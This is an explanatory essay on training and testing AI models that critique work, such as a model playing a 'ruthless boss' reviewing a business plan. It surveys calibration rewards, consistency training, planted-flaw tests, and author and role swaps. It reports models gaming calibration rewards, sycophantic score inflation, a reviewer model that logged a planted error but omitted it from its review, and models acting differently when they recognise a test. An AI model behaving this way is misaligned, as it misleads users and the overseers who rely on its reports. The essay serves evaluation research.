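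Damani and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On questions that require facts from several documents, the error was 0.37 after ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, and 0.03 after training with the Brier penalty. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On maths, the penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar kinds of question the improvement was proportionally smaller, from 0.46 to 0.21, and the model's stated confidence was still often too high.

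The Brier score can also be used without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model directly on its stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and gives an example where a misplaced 99% becomes 5%. Small changes to the reward can undo the benefit, though. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models gamed rewards that gave different amounts for a correct answer depending on the stated confidence.

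These experiments trained models to judge their own answers to questions, but the founder needs a model to judge her plan. The same scoring rule would work if the training plans came with known outcomes or inserted flaws. Judging how serious a fault is takes a further step, because seriousness is a matter of degree. A developer could ask the critic for the probability that fixing the fault would change a lender's decision, and score that estimate the same way.

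### Keeping the verdict steady when the role changes

A model could learn to criticise accurately as an ordinary assistant and still change its verdict when someone asks it to play a ruthless boss. Three methods might prevent that, though the evidence for each comes mostly from other tasks.

#### Consistency training

*Consistency training* teaches a model to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. *Position* (2026), which calls for more of this training, writes the goal as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is the prompt, g is a change that shouldn't matter, and f is the model's answer. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses pairs of multiple-choice questions. One version is a plain question, such as how inflation affects saving, and the other adds a user's wrong suggestion. The model learns to answer the second version as it would the first.

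*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two forms of consistency training on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One matched the model's written answers and the other matched its internal activations, and both reduced sycophancy about equally. The tests covered users' opinions and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), but not evaluator personas.

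For the founder, one prompt in the pair would ask for a plain review and the other would ask the model to play the boss. Copying the whole plain review would remove the boss's voice, so the training should keep only the score and the list of faults the same in both answers. It should also leave out prompts that set a stricter standard, since a boss who funds one plan in fifty ought to give a lower score.

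The method also copies any error in the plain review. If the ordinary assistant would wrongly give a plan a 9, the boss learns to give it a 9 too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods which reliably reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes in its reward, consistently made sycophancy worse. Sycophantic answers varied much less between models than reward hacking did, so a method that favours consistent answers may favour sycophantic ones. A developer should therefore correct flattery in the ordinary assistant's reviews before training the boss to match those reviews.

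#### Steering

*Steering* changes a model's activations while it writes. Researchers look for a direction that separates, say, harsh replies from gentle ones, then push the activations along it or limit how far they move. The assistant axis described earlier is one such direction. In principle, a developer could let a persona shift the activations along a direction for tone while keeping them fixed along a direction for judgment.

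A model's harsh tone may not be separable from its scoring. If models have mostly seen harsh words alongside low marks, pushing them toward harshness could lower every score. The nearest work on evaluators is *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which studies scoring bias through the activations of three open models and varies whether the prompt demands strict scoring. An instruction to score strictly sets a standard rather than a character, so the paper is weak evidence about steering a model that is playing a boss.

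#### Training for tone

Developers can also fine-tune a model to have a particular tone, but this can make it less reliable, even though tone needn't affect the facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They trained the models on 3,667 replies from real conversations, after rewriting each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content.

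The warm models' factual error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. The models did about as well as before on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. A system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

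Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the test, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they were consistently lower than the warm versions'. This is some evidence that a model can be trained to be blunt without becoming much less accurate, but a ruthless boss isn't emotionally neutral, and training a model to be contemptuous might have other effects. The tests used questions with known answers and no evaluator personas.

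The training examples were designed to change only the manner of each reply, but the models' answers changed too, so persona invariance can't be taken for granted. A company that fine-tunes an "encouraging examiner" should recheck the model's marking afterwards, even if none of the training examples mentions marks.

### Raters who dislike criticism

Preference training can teach a model to flatter, and a critic trained on people's ratings is subject to the same pressure. The contractors who worked on CriticGPT rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. They had no stake in the program being reviewed, whereas a founder rating a review of her own plan does have a stake in the plan.

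Adding a scoring rule doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a developer combines the Brier penalty with a reward for pleasing users, and users like reassurance, so the model gains 0.5 × (1 − q) for stating a low risk. On the lunch plan, the average total is

0.5 × (1 − q) − 0.21 − (q − 0.3)².

This is highest when q is 0.05. The honest answer of 30% scores 0.14 and the flattering 5% scores about 0.20, so the model learns to say 5% even though the Brier score is still part of its reward. The Brier penalty also rises very slowly near the truth. Saying 25% instead of 30% adds only 0.0025, so even a slight preference for good news will shift the answer a little.

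A developer can weaken this pressure by having someone other than the work's author rate the critique, and by telling the rater beforehand about a known fault in the work, as OpenAI did. The developer could also ask users only about the manner of a review, such as whether the boss was funny or too long-winded, and use another source to decide the reward for the verdict.

### When there is no agreed right answer

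All of these methods work best on flaws that can be checked, such as a courier missing from a plan. They help less in judging whether the founder's idea is any good, because there may be no fact to check. Wang and colleagues' reward for matching human critiques raised accuracy from 71.3% to 73.8% on a general set of comparisons, but only from 65.4% to 65.8% on a test of creative writing.

The usual substitute for a right answer is an average of human opinions. ProReviewer loses reward in proportion to the distance between its score and the human reviewers' average. If it thinks that average is equally likely to be 3 or 8, every score from 3 to 8 has the same expected reward, so it can answer 5 instead of committing to a high or low score. *ReviewRL* (2025), which trains another paper reviewer, favours papers that people rated very high or very low, so that the model doesn't learn to give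 everything a middling score.

An average also hides disagreement. If half the lenders would give the lunch plan an 8 and half would give it a 4, a score of 6 matches none of their opinions. The critic could instead state the probability that a lender would approve the plan, and training could score that forecast against real lenders' decisions. The founder would learn that opinion is split, which is more useful to her than a 6 if she has time to visit more than one bank. But lenders share prejudices, and a model trained to predict their decisions would learn them too.

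## Testing whether the criticism is real

The founder can't see how a developer trained the model that plays her ruthless boss, but a tester can find out what affects its reviews. The tester changes one thing about the work or the request, then checks whether the review changes when it should, and only then.

| Test | What the tester prepares | What to measure | How a poor reviewer could still pass |
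|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Sound documents, plus copies with known errors | Errors found, and faults invented | By spotting only the kinds of error the tester thought of |
| Quality ladder | Work at several known levels of quality | Whether scores rise with quality, and how steeply | By reacting to polish that rises along with quality |
| Author swap | One document under several claimed authors | Change in score | By giving every document the same score |
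| Role swap | One document, and roles that differ only in manner | Change in the score and in the faults listed | By making the same mistake in every role |
| Later outcomes | Reviews of work whose fate is still unknown | How well the reviews predict that fate | By predicting popularity instead of quality |

### Planted flaws

Inserted errors, which OpenAI used to train CriticGPT, can also be used to test a model's criticism. A tester could delete the courier from a complete plan and see whether the model playing the boss notices. Most published tests of this kind use scientific papers.

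In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) made 713 flawed versions of machine-learning papers, each with an error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. They then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its top ten guesses 39.1% of the time and among its top three 19.2% of the time.

Later systems find more errors, although the percentages are hard to compare because the studies use different errors and scoring rules. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running inside a program called OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of them. OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. It helped most with faulty reasoning, raising detection from 36.8%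 with a single request to 68.4%, probably because such errors often depend on something several pages earlier.

The missing courier is an omission, and omissions are especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one case Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged the possibility that the researchers had left something out. The models had easily caught his first, more basic set of errors, so he had to delete text to make the test hard enough. A test with only inserted mistakes could therefore make the boss look like a better critic than he would be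 on the founder's plan.

The role by itself contributes little. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. One of their prompts was a single sentence telling the model to write a report as if it were a journal referee. Another was 978 lines long and explained what to check. These are the percentages of errors found in the astrophysics papers:

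| Reviewer | Referee role only | Long checking instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8 | 61.0 |

The bottom row is the most instructive. In both conditions, Claude Code could run calculations and look up other papers. When given the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to check the papers' figures, but when given only the role, it just read each paper and replied. A model playing a ruthless boss may likewise have a calculator and never use it to add up the cost sheet.

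Even a short instruction to check numbers and claims can help a model find more errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and gave the papers to two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check numbers and claims against the tables and figures. In half of the reviews based on text alone, the models also described figures they had never received.

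### Counting false alarms

A reviewer that complains about everything will find most planted flaws. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning caught 66 errors but made 704 comments, about 70 per paper. Litvak didn't check the other comments, many of which may have been right, since the original papers also had faults. A tester who wants to count false alarms also needs documents without flaws.

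In an invented example, a tester has 40 business plans, 20 with a planted flaw and 20 without. A neutral reviewer flags 14 of the flawed plans and 4 of the clean ones. A strict reviewer flags 18 of the flawed plans and 12 of the clean ones.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. It assumes that each plan gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it is. The impressions from clean plans form one bell curve and those from flawed plans form another, further along the scale, and the two overlap. The reviewer flags every plan that falls above some threshold. The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

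d′ = z(share of flawed plans flagged) − z(share of clean plans flagged).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

| Reviewer | Flawed plans flagged | Clean plans flagged | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 20% | 0.52 − (−0.84) | 1.37 |
| Strict | 90% | 60% | 1.28 − 0.25 | 1.03 |

The strict reviewer catches four more flawed plans but is worse at telling flawed plans from clean ones. Lowering the threshold always produces more false alarms, but at a d′ of 1.37, a reviewer who caught 18 flawed plans would wrongly flag only about 9 clean ones. The strict reviewer wrongly flags 12, so a lower threshold alone doesn't explain its extra false alarms.

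The threshold still matters to the founder. Suppose 10 plans in 100 have a serious flaw. At the rates above, the neutral reviewer would flag 7 of those and 18 sound plans, so its flags would be right 28% of the time. The strict reviewer would flag 9 flawed plans and 54 sound ones, so its flags would be right only 14% of the time.

Forty plans are too few to show that the reviewers differ. The gap in d′ is 0.34, but its standard error is about 0.65, so chance could easily explain it. The tester would need roughly 300 plans of each kind for a gap this size to be twice its standard error. The tester should also count a flawed plan as caught only if the reviewer names the planted flaw. Otherwise, a boss who rejects a plan for its layout would get credit for finding the missing courier.

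Zubeldia and colleagues did include clean copies of their papers. But they report the share of criticisms of those copies that were clearly false, not the share of clean papers flagged, so their figures can't be used in the formula. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, however, the long checking instructions raised this share for all three models when used without tools, to between 11.5% and 22.7%.

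### Why tone is a poor guide

A model can write a severe review that sounds careful without checking the work, and precise-sounding criticism can be the least reliable kind. Among the leading systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, 30% of objections to the mathematics in clean astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those in clean machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections.

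They also tested OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. Xi and colleagues describe it as an attempt to counter the overly positive reviews that general-purpose models write and to match human reviewers' critical ratings. It found 1.1% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, and was one of the two systems with the highest rates of false criticism. The model may be too weak for the task, but it shows that a model can learn to score papers as critical reviewers do without learning to find the flaws they would criticise.

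Confident wording can also mislead, even when the reader is another model. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 conference papers to sound more or less confident while keeping the scientific content the same. Model reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. Part of this preference may be a penalty for hedging, since the cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The study tested papers, not reviews, but a model that grades criticism could have the same preference. It would then give a calibrated boss who says that office managers "may not pay" a lower grade than an overconfident one who says they never will.

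### Quality ladders

A reviewer that finds errors may still not score work sensibly, so a tester also gives it work at several known levels of quality. The founder's plan could be written in four versions: one with complete costs and a cash reserve, one without the reserve, one that also lacks the courier, and one that lacks the interviews too. The boss's score should fall from each version to the next.

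Alharbi built such a ladder from 165 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The two models, which read only the text without authors' names, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2, so an author could have learned almost nothing from either model's score.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), which used 1,441 papers, reports a less extreme version of this problem in GPT-5-mini. The model inflated its ratings of weaker papers but was closer to human reviewers on stronger ones, so its scores were least accurate for the people who most needed to hear about problems.

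Human rankings are unreliable too, though. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In both, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer that disagrees with one human ranking may therefore be no worse than a second human committee.

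A tester can avoid this by damaging one document to different degrees, as in the lunch plan ladder. Zubeldia and colleagues did something similar with single errors, ranging from a slightly changed decimal to percentages that added up to more than 100. Nearly every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, though the three strongest still caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones. The tester has to keep the quality of the prose constant while damaging the content, or the ladder will measure how well a plan reads.

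### Author swaps

An author-swap test changes only the claimed author of a document. The founder could submit her lunch plan as her own, as a friend's and as a competitor's. Sharma and colleagues found that feedback on a text often became warmer when the user claimed to have written it. The boss's scores shouldn't rise when the founder says the plan is hers.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tried a very light version of this on three current models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. He asked them to score the writing in four texts he had written and never put online, from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, which named "Sergey", "Chen", one of three chatbots or no source. He collected 152 scores for each combination of text, model and filename, for a total of 10,944.

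The filename usually changed the average score by less than 0.3 points, but the effect on individual texts was sometimes larger. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher when it came from "Chen" than from "Sergey", and a book extract 0.35 points lower. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, and the book extract 0.56 points lower. These differences partly cancel out, so a tester who reports only the average could miss that a reviewer treats many individual authors unfairly.

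How the text reached the model affected its score more than who had supposedly written it. With no source named, Claude Sonnet gave the exam answer an average of 3.56 when Popov put it directly in the prompt, 4.77 when he uploaded it as a file, and 5.57 when another Claude model passed it along. He tested this on only one text and one model. Still, if a founder pastes her plan into a chat one day and uploads it the next, a one-point change in the score may be due to the upload rather than the plan.

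Findings differ on whether an author's institution affects models' reviews. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, found a strong bias toward authors from highly ranked institutions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers in which models could tell better papers from worse ones but still rated papers higher when they appeared to come from top male authors or elite institutions. Alharbi found no such effect. Qwen gave average scores of 7.43 with no author, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an invented, modest one.

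Alharbi's result is less reassuring than it looks because the models gave nearly everything a score between 7 and 8, which left little room for favouritism to appear. They also missed most of the planted errors, whoever the author was, so they may have seemed impartial only because they weren't reading closely.

### Role swaps

A role-swap test checks whether the model's assessment stays the same when its persona changes. The tester submits the lunch plan to the ordinary assistant, a ruthless boss and a kindly mentor, with the same scoring standard in each prompt, then compares the scores and the faults each one finds. Without a shared standard, a lower score from the boss could just mean that it used a stricter one, as the strict judge did in the study by Song and colleagues.

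The tester also has to repeat each request, because scores vary even when the request stays the same. In Popov's data, 95% of Claude's scores for the same text and filename fell between about 0.5 points below their average and 0.7 points above it. A single 6 from the mentor and a single 5.5 from the boss are therefore not evidence that the role changed the score.

The tester also needs to compare verdicts one by one, not just averages. Laddha and colleagues tried six roles, including an industry reviewer and a safety reviewer, and the accuracy of their best judges varied by no more than 0.55 points. But two roles that are each right 89.5% of the time could disagree on as many as 21% of the solutions if they make their mistakes on different ones.

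The faults a model points out can also change while the score stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' study of job titles, DeepSeek emphasized theory in every role but focused more on novelty when it played a PhD student. That is reasonable if the user wants a particular point of view, but it would be a failure if the mentor mentioned the courier and the boss didn't.

*Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with the opinion implied by the user's prompt. In ordinary conversation, scores for current leading models ranged from almost zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. When the prompt was an instruction, every model became much more likely to go along with claims it otherwise resisted. "Be my ruthless boss" is an instruction, so a tester who only chats with the model about the plan could underestimate the effect of the role.

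It makes sense to combine role swaps with planted flaws, because a model that misses the same flaw in every role will still look consistent. With enough flawed and clean plans, the tester can calculate d′, a measure of how well the model tells flawed plans from sound ones, for each role. If d′ is as high for the boss as for the ordinary assistant, the role hasn't harmed that ability, however rude the boss sounds.

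### Later outcomes

Tests with planted flaws depend on the tester's idea of a flaw. An alternative is to wait and see what happens to the work.

Nguyen and colleagues approximated this with papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences in 2021 and 2022. They used citations, awards and reviewers' scores to separate strong papers from weak ones, and counted the comments each review system made. In random pairs of one strong and one weak paper, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weak paper 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

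That is impressive for a system that nobody asked to predict success, but the comparison was easy in some ways. The papers came from opposite ends of the scale, so the result doesn't show that the system could distinguish a 6 from a 7. Models released in 2026 may also have learned during training which of these papers became famous. A single request to a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached 80% with fewer than four comments per paper, so a system can do well on this test and still give authors little feedback.

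For business plans, a tester could ask the boss for the probability that the company will still be trading in two years, then score the answers with the Brier penalty. But the reviews would affect the outcomes. A founder who hears "3 out of 10" may give up, and then nobody learns whether the 3 was right. If she hears about the courier, she may fix her prices and succeed, which makes a correct warning look like a mistake. The tester can avoid both problems by withholding the reviews until the two years are over, though it would be hard to justify hiding a fatal flaw from someone about to sign a lease.

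### When a model grades the criticism

Experts need a lot of time to judge criticism. Kim and colleagues needed 45 scientists and 469 hours to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often about something important. 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. Unlike the human reviewers, the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them by making them choose their best points.

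Many testers save money by having a model do the grading. This works fairly well if the grader only has to decide whether a review mentions a known planted error. Alharbi rechecked 63 such decisions by hand and agreed with the model on 92.1% of them. Deciding whether a criticism is any good takes more judgment, so the grader's own preferences can affect the result more.

A model grader may, for example, favour AI feedback. For *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) collected 90 answers from beginners who had to explain in plain English what a piece of code did. OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on all of them, and nine teaching assistants each wrote feedback on 30. Three of the researchers then scored the feedback without knowing who had written it, using criteria such as whether it identified a flaw and gave useful guidance. The model also scored the feedback.

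The researchers thought the AI feedback was good, and only two of the nine assistants had a higher average. But o1 rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did, and rated the assistants' feedback lower. It agreed with the researchers least about whether the feedback had identified a flaw in the student's answer, which is the most important thing to measure when testing criticism. The same model wrote and graded the AI feedback, so the experiment can't show whether o1 favoured its own writing or AI writing in general. The researchers had also practised applying the scoring guide together, which o1 had not. Even so, a developer who lets a model grade the criticism it gave as a "ruthless boss" could easily conclude that the model gives better criticism than people do.

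Research on sycophancy has a related weakness. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy, for example by giving the model a persona, asking "Are you sure?" or having another model grade the answers. None of the studies reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend either asking people or using a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

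Some later work includes people. Vennemeyer and colleagues checked their measure of excess praise against teachers' judgments, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire through three studies in which people rated conversations with models. The critique is fair, but people's perceptions aren't a sufficient test. In the questionnaire studies, people reported more trust in models they rated as more excited. A founder who gets an undeserved 9 may not feel flattered, only pleased that the boss finally recognized a good plan. The tester therefore has to know how good the plan is to detect inflated feedback.

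Authors are also poor judges of criticism of their own work. When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and most complaints were about false alarms and nitpicks. Some of those complaints were surely right, but an author may also call a criticism a nitpick because it hurts.

### Comparing the reasoning with the verdict

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may reveal a gap between the model's own assessment and what the boss tells the founder. The tester can compare the boss's reasoning and verdict with an ordinary review of the same plan.

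| Ordinary review | Boss's reasoning | Boss's verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the courier | Mentions the courier | Doesn't mention it | The model noticed the flaw and left it out |
| Mentions the courier | Doesn't mention it | Doesn't mention it | The role changed what the model checked, or the reasoning is incomplete |
| Doesn't mention it | Doesn't mention it | Doesn't mention it | The model probably can't spot the flaw, so the role isn't to blame |

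The top row is the clearest sign of dishonesty. ProReviewer did something like this when it recorded a planted error in its log but left it out of the review. The middle row is ambiguous because written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reached its answer. A model may also reason in character ("I never praise anyone, so this gets a 2"). That shows the role determined the score, but it doesn't show what score the model would have given otherwise.

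A tester with deeper access to the model can look at the probabilities behind a score. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including each number it could give. Suppose a model playing a boss prints a 9 after giving 9 a probability of 55% and 6 a probability of 45%. The weighted average is 7.65, so the printed 9 hides a lot of doubt. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that biases toward certain authors were more pronounced in these probabilities than in the printed ratings. The probabilities still come from a model playing the boss, so they show how close the boss came to saying 6, but not how the ordinary assistant would rate the work.

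Probes might get closer to that. A tester could train one to predict the ordinary assistant's score from the model's internal activity while it reads a plan, then use the probe while the model plays the boss. If the probe still predicted a 6 when the boss said 9, the model would probably have kept its original assessment. But a score out of ten may not show up as clearly in that activity as the true and false claims that Sturgeon and colleagues studied. Playing the boss might also change the activity that the probe reads, in which case the prediction would be weak evidence of the model's assessment.

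### Recognizable tests and matters of taste

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. A prompt such as "find the error in this plan" reveals the test, and the model may then search harder than it would for a founder who only asks for a review. The test prompt should therefore look like an ordinary request.

A model may also notice an altered number without checking anything, because it remembers the original paper from training. Zubeldia et al. and Alharbi guarded against this by using papers published after the models' training data ended. Litvak published his planted errors even though he expected this to make them useless for future tests. He thought the method, which anyone can repeat with ten new papers, was worth more than the particular papers he used.

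As with CriticGPT's inserted bugs, planted errors may differ from the ones people really make. Litvak spread his errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. A boss who catches 71 of 100 planted flaws could catch a much smaller share of the flaws in real business plans if founders mostly make the kinds of mistake he misses.

Some judgments can't be checked against a known answer. A tester can't plant a flaw in the founder's slogan the way they can delete her courier. Even when two of Kim and colleagues' scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on how significant it was only 59.9% of the time.

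Swap tests still work in such cases because they don't need a right answer. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version fitted the style better.

With no labels, the models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the labels were reversed. The passages were the same, so the labels caused this 34.3-point difference. For people, the difference was 13.7 points. A judge whose preference follows the label isn't judging only the passage, even though nobody can prove which passage is better.

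The founder can test the boss's opinion of her slogan the same way. If he loves it when she says an agency wrote it but hates it when she says she did, she has reason to stop relying on his opinion of slogans, though the test doesn't show whether hers is any good.
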